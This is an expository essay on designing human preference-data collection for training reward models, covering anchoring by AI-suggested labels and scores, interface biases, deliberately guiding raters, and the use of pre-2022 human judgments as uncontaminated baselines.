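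Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle if people had more time, because the changes in their study depended on the outputs participants saw. A new model would bring new outputs and further changes. This is a good reason to keep the first list of criteria. When a developer collects feedback in many rounds, each with a newer model, scores from different rounds are comparable only if the standard stays the same.

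Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, compared the criteria people wrote before and after seeing outputs. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used a dietitian or a tutor. For each of three prompts, they read the prompt and wrote criteria for about 10 minutes, then read three models' outputs and revised or added criteria for about 15 minutes. Five language models also wrote criteria in the same two stages.

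Before seeing any outputs, dietitians, lay people and language models wrote quite different criteria. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian required less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of fibre and of protein. Lay people cared more about whether they could understand and use the answer, so one asked for every ingredient and the full nutrition facts. The language models mostly restated the prompt. After reading the outputs, all three groups wrote criteria about features that appeared in them.

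One would expect this convergence if outputs influence people's standards, and it suggests that the dietitians and teachers expressed their most distinctive knowledge at the start. But the evidence is qualitative and comes from only 20 people. Participants also seem to have finished both stages for one prompt before starting the next, so the outputs for the first prompt could have influenced their early criteria for the second.

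A model should not draft the rater's list of criteria. In a study by Shankar and colleagues, eight of nine participants were pleased that GPT-4's suggested criteria matched what they wanted. One participant thought seven criteria were too many, then deleted some and decided that the rest covered everything. But the participants saw GPT-4's list before writing their own, so nobody can tell how much of what they wanted came from it. Raters who struggle to start can use general questions instead, such as "What would make this answer useless?" or "What must it warn the user about?"

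### The effort and the noise

Dietz, in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, accepts that raters who grade before seeing a machine's score avoid anchoring, but objects that they then have no support in a difficult task. A rater who must give a long answer a single number against a complex list of requirements may misread a requirement or overlook part of the answer, and another rater will make different mistakes. She argues that this wastes expertise and makes people disengage.

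Voting can remove much of this noise. If each rater picks the better output 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote of three raters will be right about 78% of the time, and a majority vote of five about 84%. But five raters cost five times as much as one, and voting helps less when raters make the same mistakes.

Dietz proposes changing the task. Experts decide which pieces of information, called nuggets, a good answer to each request must contain, and a language model then searches a large number of outputs for them. The experts can spend their time deciding what matters instead of reading hundreds of similar answers. This is close to scoring outputs against criteria that raters wrote first, and nobody has to give a single overall score.

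Using a model to do the matching brings back some risk of bias, because it may recognise a nugget more readily in phrasing like its own and so favour models from its own family. The matcher should come from a different family from the model in training, and people should judge a random sample of the same cases before seeing its decisions. If the matcher reports nuggets that people can't find, and does so more often for the model in training than for other models, its scores are not independent of that model.

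Criteria are slow to write but can be reused. At the 10 minutes per prompt that Szymanski and colleagues report and the £12 an hour assumed earlier, a list of criteria costs £2, more than three times the £0.60 for one comparison. If the developer uses the list on ten pairs of outputs, it adds £0.20 per pair, plus the cost of checking.

### Preferences that form during the task

All of this assumes that the rater has a preference worth recording. Wu, whose experiments with swapped training labels appear above, also tested whether raters notice when their own choices are swapped. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, the page after their choice presented the other answer as the one they had selected as better, and participants were asked why. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

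In one example, the participant chose an answer that explained why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The next page instead showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate. If people will defend a choice they didn't make, their first choice may not have expressed much of a preference, in which case locking it would only preserve an arbitrary choice.

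The reasons that participants wrote suggest otherwise in many cases. Wu used language models, with some manual checks, to match each reason to the answer it described, so the shares are approximate. In 34.5% of the swaps, the participant reported nothing wrong but gave a reason that fitted their original choice, and so still reflected their first judgment. In another 21%, the reason had adapted to the swapped-in answer. A further 35.5% of the reasons were too vague to match to either answer.

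The experiment also differed from ordinary labelling, where raters usually don't have to justify their choices and professional tools often keep both answers in view, which would make a swap easier to notice. Raters who miss a swap haven't necessarily changed their minds, though Wu cites earlier experiments in which people's later choices followed the swapped ones.

A preference can be independent of the model even if the rater formed it a minute ago, as long as the rater had not yet seen the model's outputs. A rater who settles on "ask directly" after reading only the prompt has done so without the model's help, but if the rater has already read two outputs, those outputs may have influenced the choice. Wu also recommends methods that make people state their criteria before they commit to a choice.

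Wu's result is also a reason to lock labels. If raters can't reliably tell which answer they picked a few seconds earlier, asking them to confirm their labels afterwards won't reveal whether something changed those labels. The software has to save each choice when the rater makes it, and no later screen should be able to overwrite it.

To estimate how often a rater's first answer is a slip, the collector can repeat one item in ten a week later, still without showing any output or suggestion. Suppose raters give the same answer 80% of the time on questions with two options. If slips are independent and equally likely in both rounds, about 89% of answers match the rater's settled preference. Items on which raters often contradict themselves carry little information about anyone's preferences.

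## Showing model outputs without steering the rater

Most preference data comes from raters who read two model outputs and choose one, regardless of what they recorded beforehand. Raters have to see the outputs, but the collector decides what else is on the screen, and much of it can push them toward one answer. The evidence of this influence is strongest for suggested labels and displayed scores, because researchers have compared people who saw them with people who did not. The evidence is weaker for most other parts of the screen, but the safeguards are usually easy to apply.

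| Part of the screen | What to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested labels and scores | Hide | Controlled experiments |
| Critiques | Hide, or show only after the rater has answered | Observational, plus an experiment on number estimates |
| Other raters' votes | Hide | Experiments on predictions built from other people's ratings |
| Model names | Hide until the project ends | Standard practice, with little direct measurement |
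| Left or right position | Randomize | Known order effects in other tasks |
| Speed of display | Equalize | Plausible, but not measured |
| Formatting | Equalize where this loses no content | Known biases |
| Tone and length | Leave in place and measure the effect | A controlled experiment on tone |
| Wording of the question | Fix before collection starts | Small experiments |

### Suggested labels

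Schroeder and colleagues ran the clearest test of suggested labels, with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, five crowdworkers read each of 200 excerpts from community discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. They picked any of 20 themes that applied, such as the influence of family and friends. A theme counted if at least three of the five chose it. Each annotator used one of four versions of the interface:

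- no suggestions (the control)
- GPT-4's labels listed after the excerpt under "Suggested tags"
- the same list under "Suggested tags from AI"
- GPT-4's labels already highlighted among the options

The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that annotators also chose. The ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions.

| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
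|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Without suggestions, the majority left out 60% of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, the share it accepted rose by 41 to 47 percentage points, so suggestions changed the majority's decision on roughly 70% to 80% of the labels it had left out. The 38% at full agreement came from the highlighted labels, which suggests that raters follow suggestions more uniformly when accepting them takes no effort. *Bias in the Loop* found a similar effect when raters had to type a correction for each suggestion they rejected.

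The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better. Schroeder and colleagues scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided annotators and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions. When Meta's Llama 3.1 supplied the suggestions, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, so the two models' labels matched each other more closely than either model's matched those of unaided people. A test set that raters built with one company's suggestions would therefore probably inflate the score of another company's model too.

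Some themes changed far more than the average. Without help, majorities of raters found only four excerpts in which people said they had based their decision on data. With GPT-4's list on screen, they found 19, which moved data into a tie for the second most common personal motivation. Someone studying these discussions would have drawn a different conclusion about why people got vaccinated.

Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although the assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. Assisted annotators felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed the built-in test questions about as often as the control group.

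The experiment had no expert reference, so it can't show that the assisted labels were worse. With 20 themes to remember, people working alone may overlook some that a suggestion would bring to mind. Raters who choose between two answers can't overlook an option, so suggestions may influence them less. However, the assisted labels depend on the model whether or not they are worse, and a developer who wants GPT-4's labels can get them directly from GPT-4 without paying five people.

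Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Annotators who were told matched GPT-4's labels about as often as those who weren't, rated the suggestions as equally helpful, and took almost the same time (78.8 seconds against 78.0). Those who weren't told may have guessed. Telling raters is still honest, but a collector shouldn't count it as a safeguard.

Suggestions can also influence experts, including their choice of categories. Choi and colleagues asked their four policy experts to list the topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two experts worked alone and found 14 and 21 topics, which they merged into a list of 27. The other two started from GPT-4's list of 22 topics and settled on 12, mostly by grouping or deleting its suggestions rather than adding their own.

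All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. Five of these did not appear in GPT-4's list in any form, including policing and surveillance, which the experts strongly defended. Most of the five came up rarely in the interviews, but civil society advocacy covered about 16% of the first set. With only two experts in each group, the difference could come from the people or the interviews they read. Still, it's a further reason for people to write the list of options themselves, because raters are more likely to trim a model's list than to notice what is missing.

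These experts did work faster with suggestions when they later assigned topics to new transcripts. Their average speed rose from 96 to 225 words a minute, excluding one expert who was interrupted. Their agreement with GPT-4 also rose, from 0.44 to 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The experts who had worked with suggestions at the first stage questioned GPT-4's broad labels at the start, then grew comfortable with them. Raters who speed up and agree with the suggestions more as a project goes on may have stopped checking them.

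Linguists have long built collections of grammatically analysed sentences by having people correct the output of a parser, a program that marks how the words in a sentence relate to each other. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) found that this procedure anchored annotators to the parser's output. It made parsers look more accurate than they were, and it produced worse annotations than people made without a parser. The lower quality is evidence against the common defence that people will keep good suggestions and fix the rest.

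### Displayed scores and other people's votes

The best evidence on displayed scores comes from recommender systems, which predict how much a person will like a film or product from other people's ratings. These systems often show the prediction next to the box where the person enters a rating, which then becomes data for later predictions, much as a label trains the next reward model. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues found that people tended to rate toward the displayed prediction, whether or not it was accurate. People could detect systems that manipulated their predictions, but a reward model that slightly favours the style of its own model family is probably harder to notice.

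*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) reports three laboratory experiments, two of them on television programmes. The experiments shifted the displayed predictions by different amounts, and ratings moved in proportion to the shift. For example, if the weight of advice is 0.3, a displayed score that is one point too high raises the rating by 0.3 points, and one that is two points too high raises it by 0.6. On this evidence, even small errors in a displayed score influence ratings, so showing raters the scores of a fairly accurate reward model is not safe.

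Correcting the ratings afterwards doesn't work well. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* compared an algorithm that adjusted anchored ratings with interfaces designed to reduce anchoring while people were rating. The researchers called the algorithm "very problematic", most likely because anchoring affected different people and items differently. A control arm measures only the average shift, so it can't repair assisted labels either.

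Recommender predictions are built from other people's ratings, so these results are also a reason to hide other raters' votes. If the second and third raters see the first vote and copy it, the majority is no more reliable than one rater. If the first rater followed a model's suggestion, raters who copy that vote also follow the model, even if the software hid the suggestion from them. Running totals, agreement scores and leaderboards have the same problem.

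### Critiques

Raters may miss mistakes if they can't see a model's critique, which is its written explanation of what is wrong with an answer. But in Shi and colleagues' comparison, raters who saw candidate answers with reasons corrected the model less often than unaided raters. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing the model's confidence, or several alternatives, might reduce the influence of suggestions, but they did not test this. Shi and colleagues' raters already had three alternatives to choose from, so offering more alternatives may not help much.

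If a project needs critiques, it should show them late. In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) asked 289 people to estimate eight quantities, such as the length of the Nile. Everyone saw background information and a number that was clearly too high or too low. When the number came first, estimates ended up on average 51% of the way from that number to the truth, compared with 68% when the background came first. The researchers give the size of this difference as 0.52 standard deviations, but their averages and spreads imply about 0.8, so the exact size is uncertain. In their second experiment, with 175 people, the order mattered more when people also had to remember a six-digit number. Long answers may strain memory in a similar way.

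These were estimates of facts, not preferences, and numbers shown late still influenced people. It is safer to show critiques only after the software has locked the rater's first answer, because the label then can't change.

### Names, positions and timing

compar:IA, a public website run by the French government, is a good example of a screen that hides model names. Visitors type any prompt, read two anonymous answers side by side, and vote for one. The site then reveals which models wrote them, along with an estimate of the energy used. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026. They chose a blind comparison to keep opinions about brands out of the votes.

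Revealing the models' names after every vote suits compar:IA, which also aims to teach the public about AI, but it suits a paid project less well. A rater who sees the names after each of 500 comparisons may learn to recognise one model's habits, so later comparisons are no longer blind. The software should keep the names hidden until the project ends and remove outputs in which a model names itself or its maker.

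Position is the easiest source of bias to control. Suppose raters tend to favour the left-hand answer, and this is worth half a point in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the software always puts the model in training on the left, that model will beat equally good answers 62% of the time. If the software chooses sides at random, the advantage cancels out between equally good answers. Clear preferences lose a little strength, so an answer that is one point better wins 72% of the time instead of 73%. If the software also stores the side, the collector can estimate the advantage, b, directly:

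P(left) = exp(r(left) + b) / [exp(r(left) + b) + exp(r(right))]

Termignon and colleagues also warn that faster models may seem more fluent or reliable. They did not measure this effect on compar:IA, where models must write each answer while the visitor waits. A paid project can generate both outputs in advance and display them together, which removes the difference in speed.

Hidden system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give models, can also make a comparison unfair. At first, compar:IA ran open models without a system prompt, while commercial models usually came with their own. At least one open model needed a custom system prompt to perform comparably. Collectors should record every model's system prompt and keep it the same throughout a batch.

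### The answers themselves

Even with everything else hidden, raters still react to how an answer looks and sounds. Termignon and colleagues list several such biases, mostly from other researchers' work:

- a preference for longer, more confident or more conversational answers, and for emojis
- too much weight on the opening words of an answer
- a preference for answers that flatter the reader or agree with them
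- a preference for certain formatting, such as lists

They say these are hard to eliminate during collection because they reflect how people judge, and they publish the votes so that others can study them. They also note that some visitors may vote without reading both answers carefully.

Formatting is the easiest of these cues to remove. A script can strip out emojis, bold text and headings and show both answers in the same font. It should keep numbered steps and code when the reader needs them. If the developer wants to know which formatting people like, raters can compare the same text in two formats in a separate task.

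Tone is harder, because it is part of the answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the effect of tone by giving models a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each output and could use Google or Wikipedia to check facts. The researchers also checked 300 outputs. The table shows the share of outputs that each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

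| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious outputs, but only about one for every eleven the researchers marked in authoritative outputs. This gap is large, even considering that the researchers knew what they were testing and that the 300 outputs included only about 60 of each version, counting the versions in simple and complex language. The cautious outputs contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

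Assertive outputs also scored higher on overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation does not prove that tone raised the scores. If it did, training would reward confident wording even when the facts are wrong, and raters would notice fewer of the errors. Hosking and colleagues found early signs of this in Llama 2, which sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of quality, though the models also differed in other ways.

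A collector can measure the effect of a confident tone on a small sample. An editor changes only the words in an answer that express confidence, so that both versions make the same claims. Different raters then compare each version with the same third answer. If the confident version wins 60% of the time and the cautious one 50%, the confident tone raises the log-odds of winning by about 0.4. Asking a model to rewrite the answer is riskier because it may change more than the tone. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the instruction to be cautious raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

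Checklists on the screen also influence raters' choices. Hosking and colleagues asked one group to score overall quality and another to do so after checking for specific errors. In almost every case, the second group's scores were more closely tied to the errors on the list. This effect helps a developer who wants raters to care about those errors, but it is another reason not to let a model write the checklist.

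Asking about each quality separately does not make the judgments fully independent. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed annotators an answer to a different prompt. Annotators marked these answers as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A rater who dislikes an answer for one reason may therefore find other faults in it.

### Which answers to compare

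If both answers come from the model in training, raters can only choose between two versions of what that model does, and any preference they have for its style stays hidden. If raters give AI assistants' style the one-point bonus from the earlier example, the bonus cancels out when both answers are in that style, however many comparisons they make. It shows only when an answer in that style is compared with one in a different style, such as an answer written by a person.

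Answers from unrelated models reveal less, because assistants share many habits. If 0.7 of the one-point bonus is for features that both companies' models have, only 0.3 affects the comparison, and the model in training wins 57% of the time against an equally good answer. Such comparisons can therefore show whether raters have become used to this particular model, but testing whether they have become used to AI writing in general requires human answers.

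A human answer may also lose to a model's because it is worse. Hosking and colleagues included human-written references, such as professional news summaries and how-to guides, among the outputs they tested. Raters gave the references an average of 3.62 out of 5 for overall quality, while the four models scored between 3.49 and 3.79. Crowdworkers also marked more factual errors in the references than in any model's outputs. Newer models would probably beat human answers more often. If the human answers in a data set are mostly careless, the reward model may learn to penalise anything that sounds human.

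To check whether raters prefer model answers out of habit, the collector can include these pairs of human and model answers in the earlier comparison of low-exposure raters and regular AI users. If the low-exposure raters reject the human answers just as often as the regular users do, those answers are probably worse. The collector can also score both answers against criteria that raters wrote after seeing only the prompt. Writers should work without AI, and the software should display their answers in the same font and formatting as the models' answers, so that raters can't identify them at a glance.

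Most pairs should still come from the current model, since developers need on-policy data. As a starting point, a project might include a human answer in one pair out of ten and an answer from another company's model in a second pair out of ten. At the earlier rate of £12 an hour, a human answer that takes ten minutes costs £2, or £0.40 per pair if the collector uses it in five pairs.

Licences may limit what a developer can do with answers from other companies' models. For example, people can use the commercial models' answers in compar:IA's published data for analysis and evaluation, but not for training. A developer can still use pairs containing such answers to measure raters' habits, and leave them out of the training data.

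### Influencing raters on purpose

An algorithm that learns from people's choices assumes some rule for how they turn what they value into choices. If raters follow a different rule, the algorithm learns the wrong values even when they answer honestly. Researchers usually change the assumed rule to describe people better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes changing the task so that people's choices follow the rule.

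A lottery illustrates the difference between two rules that raters might follow. Under *partial return*, raters add up what happened, so winning the lottery is better than losing it. Under *regret*, they judge how far each decision fell short of the best one available, so buying a ticket was a mistake even if it won. An algorithm that assumes raters follow one rule will misread those who follow the other.

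Participants in the experiments learned a simple delivery game in which each move cost one point, a coin earned one and reaching the goal earned 50. They then compared pairs of routes. The researchers tried three ways of moving their choices toward a chosen rule:

- **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed each route's partial return or regret. With about 40 people in each group, choices moved clearly toward whichever rule matched the number.
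- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two numbers and practised using it. With ten people in each group, this also worked clearly in the same game. When participants moved to a new game, training in partial return still had an effect, but training in regret did not, possibly because it was tiring.
- **Changing the question.** The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices slightly toward partial return, with nine people in each group. Asking which showed "better decision-making" had no clear effect.

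In most cases, the algorithm then learned a reward function that led to better play. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged this by comparing graphs. In one case, training people in partial return made their choices follow the rule more closely, but the learned reward function was worse. Better agreement between labels and an algorithm's assumptions therefore doesn't guarantee a better reward function.

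The strongest argument for guiding raters is that no interface is neutral. Even the wording of "Which path do you prefer?" influences the answers, whether or not the developer has thought about it. Proponents also cite experiments in which people changed their judgments when they believed their answers would train an AI. Deciding openly what raters should consider, and teaching it well, may be better than leaving each rater to guess.

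Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their method changes how people express their values but not the values themselves. They assumed this in their experiments, where they gave everyone the same table of points and never tested whether people's own values had changed. Raters of chatbot answers have no such table, and those who form a preference while answering may form a different one if the question changes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also say that their methods mainly concern sequences of decisions, because the rules they compare mostly give the same result for a single answer. The methods may matter more as developers train AI agents on long tasks.

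Influencing raters in this way can be compatible with independence. If people write the question and the training before collection starts, without looking at the model's outputs, raters would receive the same instructions whatever the model was like, so their labels depend on the developer's instructions but not on the model. This approach suits the extension role, in which raters apply the designers' policy. It is poorly suited to the authority role, because a developer who trains raters in how to weigh a disputed question has partly answered it for them.

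In the delivery game, the researchers could calculate each route's true score and show it to raters. A chatbot developer has only the reward model's estimate, and showing it would anchor raters to the model they are supposed to correct. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat the displayed numbers as a proof of concept that real projects can't use, because calculating them requires knowing the reward function in advance.

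If the developer tries several wordings of a question and keeps the one whose labels the reward model predicts best, the choice of question then depends on the reward model and favours wordings that lead raters to agree with it. It is safer to choose between wordings by how consistently raters answer the same item a week later, without seeing suggestions, or by how well their labels match reference labels that experts wrote without AI.

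The collector can also randomly assign raters to one of two reasonable wordings of the question and compare the results. If the model in training wins 55% of comparisons when the question is "Which answer is better?" and 65% when it is "Which answer would you rather receive?", the developer has to decide which question's results to train on.

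## Using human judgments recorded before 2022

Hiding suggestions, screening raters and supervising sessions are meant to limit the influence of models on people who already encounter them in daily life. A pre-2022 baseline, meaning human text and judgments from before AI writing became common, mostly avoids that influence. But nobody can collect more of this data, and most of what survives is text without any judgment of its quality.

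A cut-off at the end of 2021 falls eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) reports the results of running an AI-text detector on almost half a million English web pages from an archive that copies the web about once a month. The detector flagged about 1% of the pages copied in 2021 and 2022. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), a stronger commercial detector gave very low figures for the same period, so most of that 1% was probably false alarms. By July 2026, the share flagged had reached 10%, and 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release.

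### What survives

People collecting feedback can draw on text archives, word counts from the wordfreq project, opinion surveys, Reddit votes in the Stanford Human Preferences data set, and human comparisons that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2020 and 2022.

| Record | Dates | What people recorded | How a model could have influenced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text archives | Up to 2021, if the collector checks | Writing, with no judgment of it | Hardly at all |
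| wordfreq | Language up to about 2021 | Which words people used, and how often | A little, through automated spam |
| Opinion surveys | The longest-running began decades ago | Answers to fixed questions | Hardly at all before 2022 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit posts up to the end of 2022 | Votes on answers that people wrote | Only in the latest posts |
| OpenAI's summary comparisons | Published in 2020 | Choices between summaries | Models wrote most of the summaries |
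| Anthropic's comparisons | Published in April 2022 | Choices between an assistant's replies | Models wrote the replies, and raters talked with them at length |

John Graham-Cumming, a former chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, keeps an online catalogue of pre-AI sources called Low-background Steel. It is named after steel made before the first nuclear tests, which makers of radiation detectors valued because later steel absorbed traces of fallout from the air. The catalogue points to sources such as a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022 and the public-domain books of Project Gutenberg. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Zittrain, 2025) describes a larger collection of 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library, about 242 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Newer books are also for sale. *AI companies are buying up old books* (Toohey, 2026) relays a report that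 the book-database firm ISBNdb is pitching printed books from before 2022 to AI laboratories.

Burden, Chiodo and colleagues point out in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* that web pages are easy to backdate. A copy that an archive made before 2022 is therefore better evidence of a web page's age than the date on the page. This is less of a problem for printed books, which are hard to backdate.

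The wordfreq project estimated how often people use each word in more than 40 languages. 404 Media lists its sources as Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books, websites, Twitter and Reddit. Its creator, Robyn Speer, stopped updating it because of generated text on the web, and because Twitter and Reddit had started charging for data that used to be free. Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has 'polluted the data'* quotes her note: "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans." The last version is still available, and a collector can use it to check whether raters' written reasons contain words that a model overuses far more often than people's language used to.

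Surveys record people's judgments about issues, not about answers. The General Social Survey has asked Americans some of the same questions since 1972. A developer can ask a model one of these questions and compare its position with the spread of human responses from before 2022. Two rounds from before 2022 aren't necessarily comparable, though, because the pandemic moved the 2021 round mostly online after decades of face-to-face interviews.

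Stanford Human Preferences comes closest to preference data free of model influence. It holds about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments, each pair answering the same post, from 18 forums on subjects such as cooking and legal advice. An early comment can collect more votes because more people saw it, so the researchers looked for pairs in which the later comment had the higher score. The data set gives the time of each comment, so a collector can drop comments written after 2021. However, voters can usually see a comment's score before they vote, and they may reward a joke over a correct answer.

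OpenAI's 2020 data set contains about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Its raters had no chatbot to consult, but OpenAI's models wrote most of the summaries, which limited what raters could choose. Some pairs include a summary by the post's author, and these are a good starting point for a collector who wants human text.

Anthropic released its comparisons seven months before ChatGPT came out. Crowdworkers talked with an assistant and chose between two replies at each turn, picking the more helpful one or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. Wu's experiments with swapped labels used this data set. The raters' judgments are independent of every current model, but not of the assistant they were talking to. For the later batches, Anthropic had trained that assistant on earlier feedback.

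### The case for a right of access

Burden and colleagues, a group of lawyers and AI researchers writing in the online digest of a Harvard law and technology journal, begin with model collapse, the gradual loss of quality when developers keep retraining models on model output. Suppose 1% of people wear red hats and the rest wear blue. A random sample of 20 people has an 82% chance of containing no red hats. A model trained on such a sample writes only about blue hats, its text enters the web, and red hats make up a smaller share of the next dataset. If that share falls to 0.5%, the chance of missing them rises to 90%.

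Companies that collected data before 2022 don't have this problem, and newcomers cannot collect such data now. Providers of e-mail, messaging and spelling checkers hold private text from before 2022 that was never on the public web. Burden and colleagues add that established companies also have an advantage in human feedback, because millions of users rate their models' answers or choose between two of them. Newcomers need users to help improve their models, but have trouble attracting them without a good model.

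European competition law could in principle force a company to share such data. The claimant would have to show that the company dominates its market and abuses that position by refusing access without justification. Burden and colleagues concede that these conditions are very hard to meet, that cases take a very long time, and that a company can cite copyright, trade secrets or privacy. It is also unclear whether a court would order a copy of the data, access through an interface, or training that leaves the data where it is. Germany passed a rule in 2021 aimed at access to digital data, but it has not yet proved effective.

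They therefore propose a trustee that would store pre-2022 data, add any newer data it could verify, and give developers access for a fee, perhaps with free use for non-commercial research. They would also require holders of large clean data sets to share them for reasonable compensation. Large AI platforms would have to let competitors offer their models to the platforms' users, so that newcomers could collect their own feedback.

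Burden and colleagues raise the main objections themselves. A single huge store of personal text would be a privacy risk, and someone could hack it or deliberately contaminate it. The trustee would have to stay honest, solvent and politically independent for decades. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how badly contamination will affect future models, and they base their case partly on precaution. The Pew figures partly support their urgency, since more than a third of recent dated pages show signs of AI writing. But only 10% to 15% of sampled pages carry a date, and nine in ten pages overall still appear to be human-written.

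Sharing a chatbot's users among developers would make the market fairer, but these people read that chatbot's answers every day, so their preference data would pass its influence on to more developers. If every developer trains on the store of old judgments, nobody can use it as a test. A trustee could prevent this by keeping some of those judgments private, running developers' reward models on them, and returning only the scores.

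### A fixed test for the reward model

Old comparisons can show whether successive reward models are drifting away from people's earlier choices. The developer counts how often each version gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. The labels never change, so any change in the result comes from the reward model.

Suppose a developer tests two versions of its model on 2,000 pairs of Reddit answers from before 2022. The earlier version agrees with the votes 68% of the time and the later one 63%, while accuracy on the developer's own recent test labels rises from 72% to 77%. If the developer checked only its own labels, it would see the improvement and miss the decline.

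Because both versions judge the same pairs, the uncertainty depends only on the pairs where they differ. If the earlier version alone is right on 220 pairs and the later one alone on 120, the difference is 100 pairs, or 5 points, and its standard error is

√(220 + 120 − 100² / 2,000) / 2,000 ≈ 0.009, or 0.9 points

The drop is therefore far too large to be chance, but it could have more than one cause. The later version may have learned current raters' preference for the assistant's style, or training on long technical answers may have made it worse at judging short Reddit comments. Reading some of the 220 pairs is the quickest way to tell which. If the later version keeps choosing whichever comment sounds more like an assistant, style is the likely cause.

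Votes are noisy and no reward model should agree with all of them, so only changes in the score between versions matter. The OpenAI and Anthropic comparisons are a less sensitive test, because models from 2020 to 2022 made mistakes that current models rarely make. A reward model can spot those mistakes and still misjudge two polished answers from a current model.

### A reference for detecting AI text

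No chatbot wrote the text in a 2021 archive, so any text a detector flags there is almost certainly a false alarm. The collector can therefore use the archive to measure the detector's specificity, which is needed to correct for AI use among raters. Veselovsky and colleagues used older human summaries as a reference in the same way in their studies of crowd workers.

False alarms vary with the kind of text. Across the 2021 and 2022 copies in the Pew Research Center data, the detector flagged about 1.1% of pages on .com addresses and 0.5% on .edu addresses, which mostly belong to American universities. In 2026, it flagged 9.4% of .com pages and 1.0% of .edu pages. About one in nine of the 2026 flags on .com pages may therefore be a false alarm, compared with half on .edu pages. Applying a single error rate to both would give a badly wrong estimate for universities. The .edu figure for 2026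 rests on only about 16 flagged pages.

The old text must therefore resemble what raters write. The best source is the comments that raters left in the collector's own earlier projects, because web pages are a poor reference for the two-sentence reasons raters give for their choices. Old text can't be used to measure a detector's sensitivity, because it contains no AI writing.

People's own writing may have changed since 2021. If some honest raters have picked up words such as "delve" from reading chatbot output, a detector will wrongly flag their writing more often than it flags text from 2021. The specificity measured on the old text will then be too high for today's raters, and the corrected estimate will overstate their AI use.

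Two good detectors can also disagree about single documents. Pew Research Center compared its detector with the commercial one on 62,370 pages. They agreed on 96% of pages, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.61, because it discounts agreement expected by chance, which is high when most pages are human-written. Pew's researchers conclude that a detector is suitable for tracking the share of AI-written pages over time, but that its result for a single page isn't definitive.

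### Repeating an old task

A collector can also give an old comparison to new raters and see whether they choose differently. Suppose that 62% of 1,000 raters preferred answer A to answer B in 2021, and that 55% of 1,000 new raters prefer it now. Each rater judged the pair once. The difference is 7 points, and its standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points

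The true difference is therefore probably between 3 and 11 points. Something has changed, but at least three different sequences of events would produce the same numbers.

**People changed their minds.** Perhaps answer A recommends something that has since gone out of fashion, and a net 7 raters in 100 now prefer B for reasons unrelated to AI.

**The pool of raters changed.** A different mix of raters can change the result even if no one's opinion changes. Suppose that in both years, 68% of people under 40 and 48% of older people prefer A. If 70% of the earlier raters were under 40, A would win 62% of the time. If only 35% of the later raters are under 40, A would win 55% of the time.

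**Models influenced the new raters.** Suppose 20% of the new raters ask a chatbot and choose A only 27% of the time, while the rest choose as people did in 2021. Overall, raters again choose A 55% of the time. A mild preference shared by all the raters could have the same effect. If B sounds more like an assistant, a preference of 0.29 points for that style in the Bradley-Terry formula lowers A from 62% to 55%.

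More information can rule out some of these histories. If the old data set includes raters' ages, the collector can weight the new raters to match, and in the second history the drop disappears. But many public data sets give little or no information about individual raters. Surveys that asked the same question many times before 2022 can show whether opinion was already moving. If support fell by a point a year from 2014 to 2021, a further drop of 5 points by 2026 fits the existing trend.

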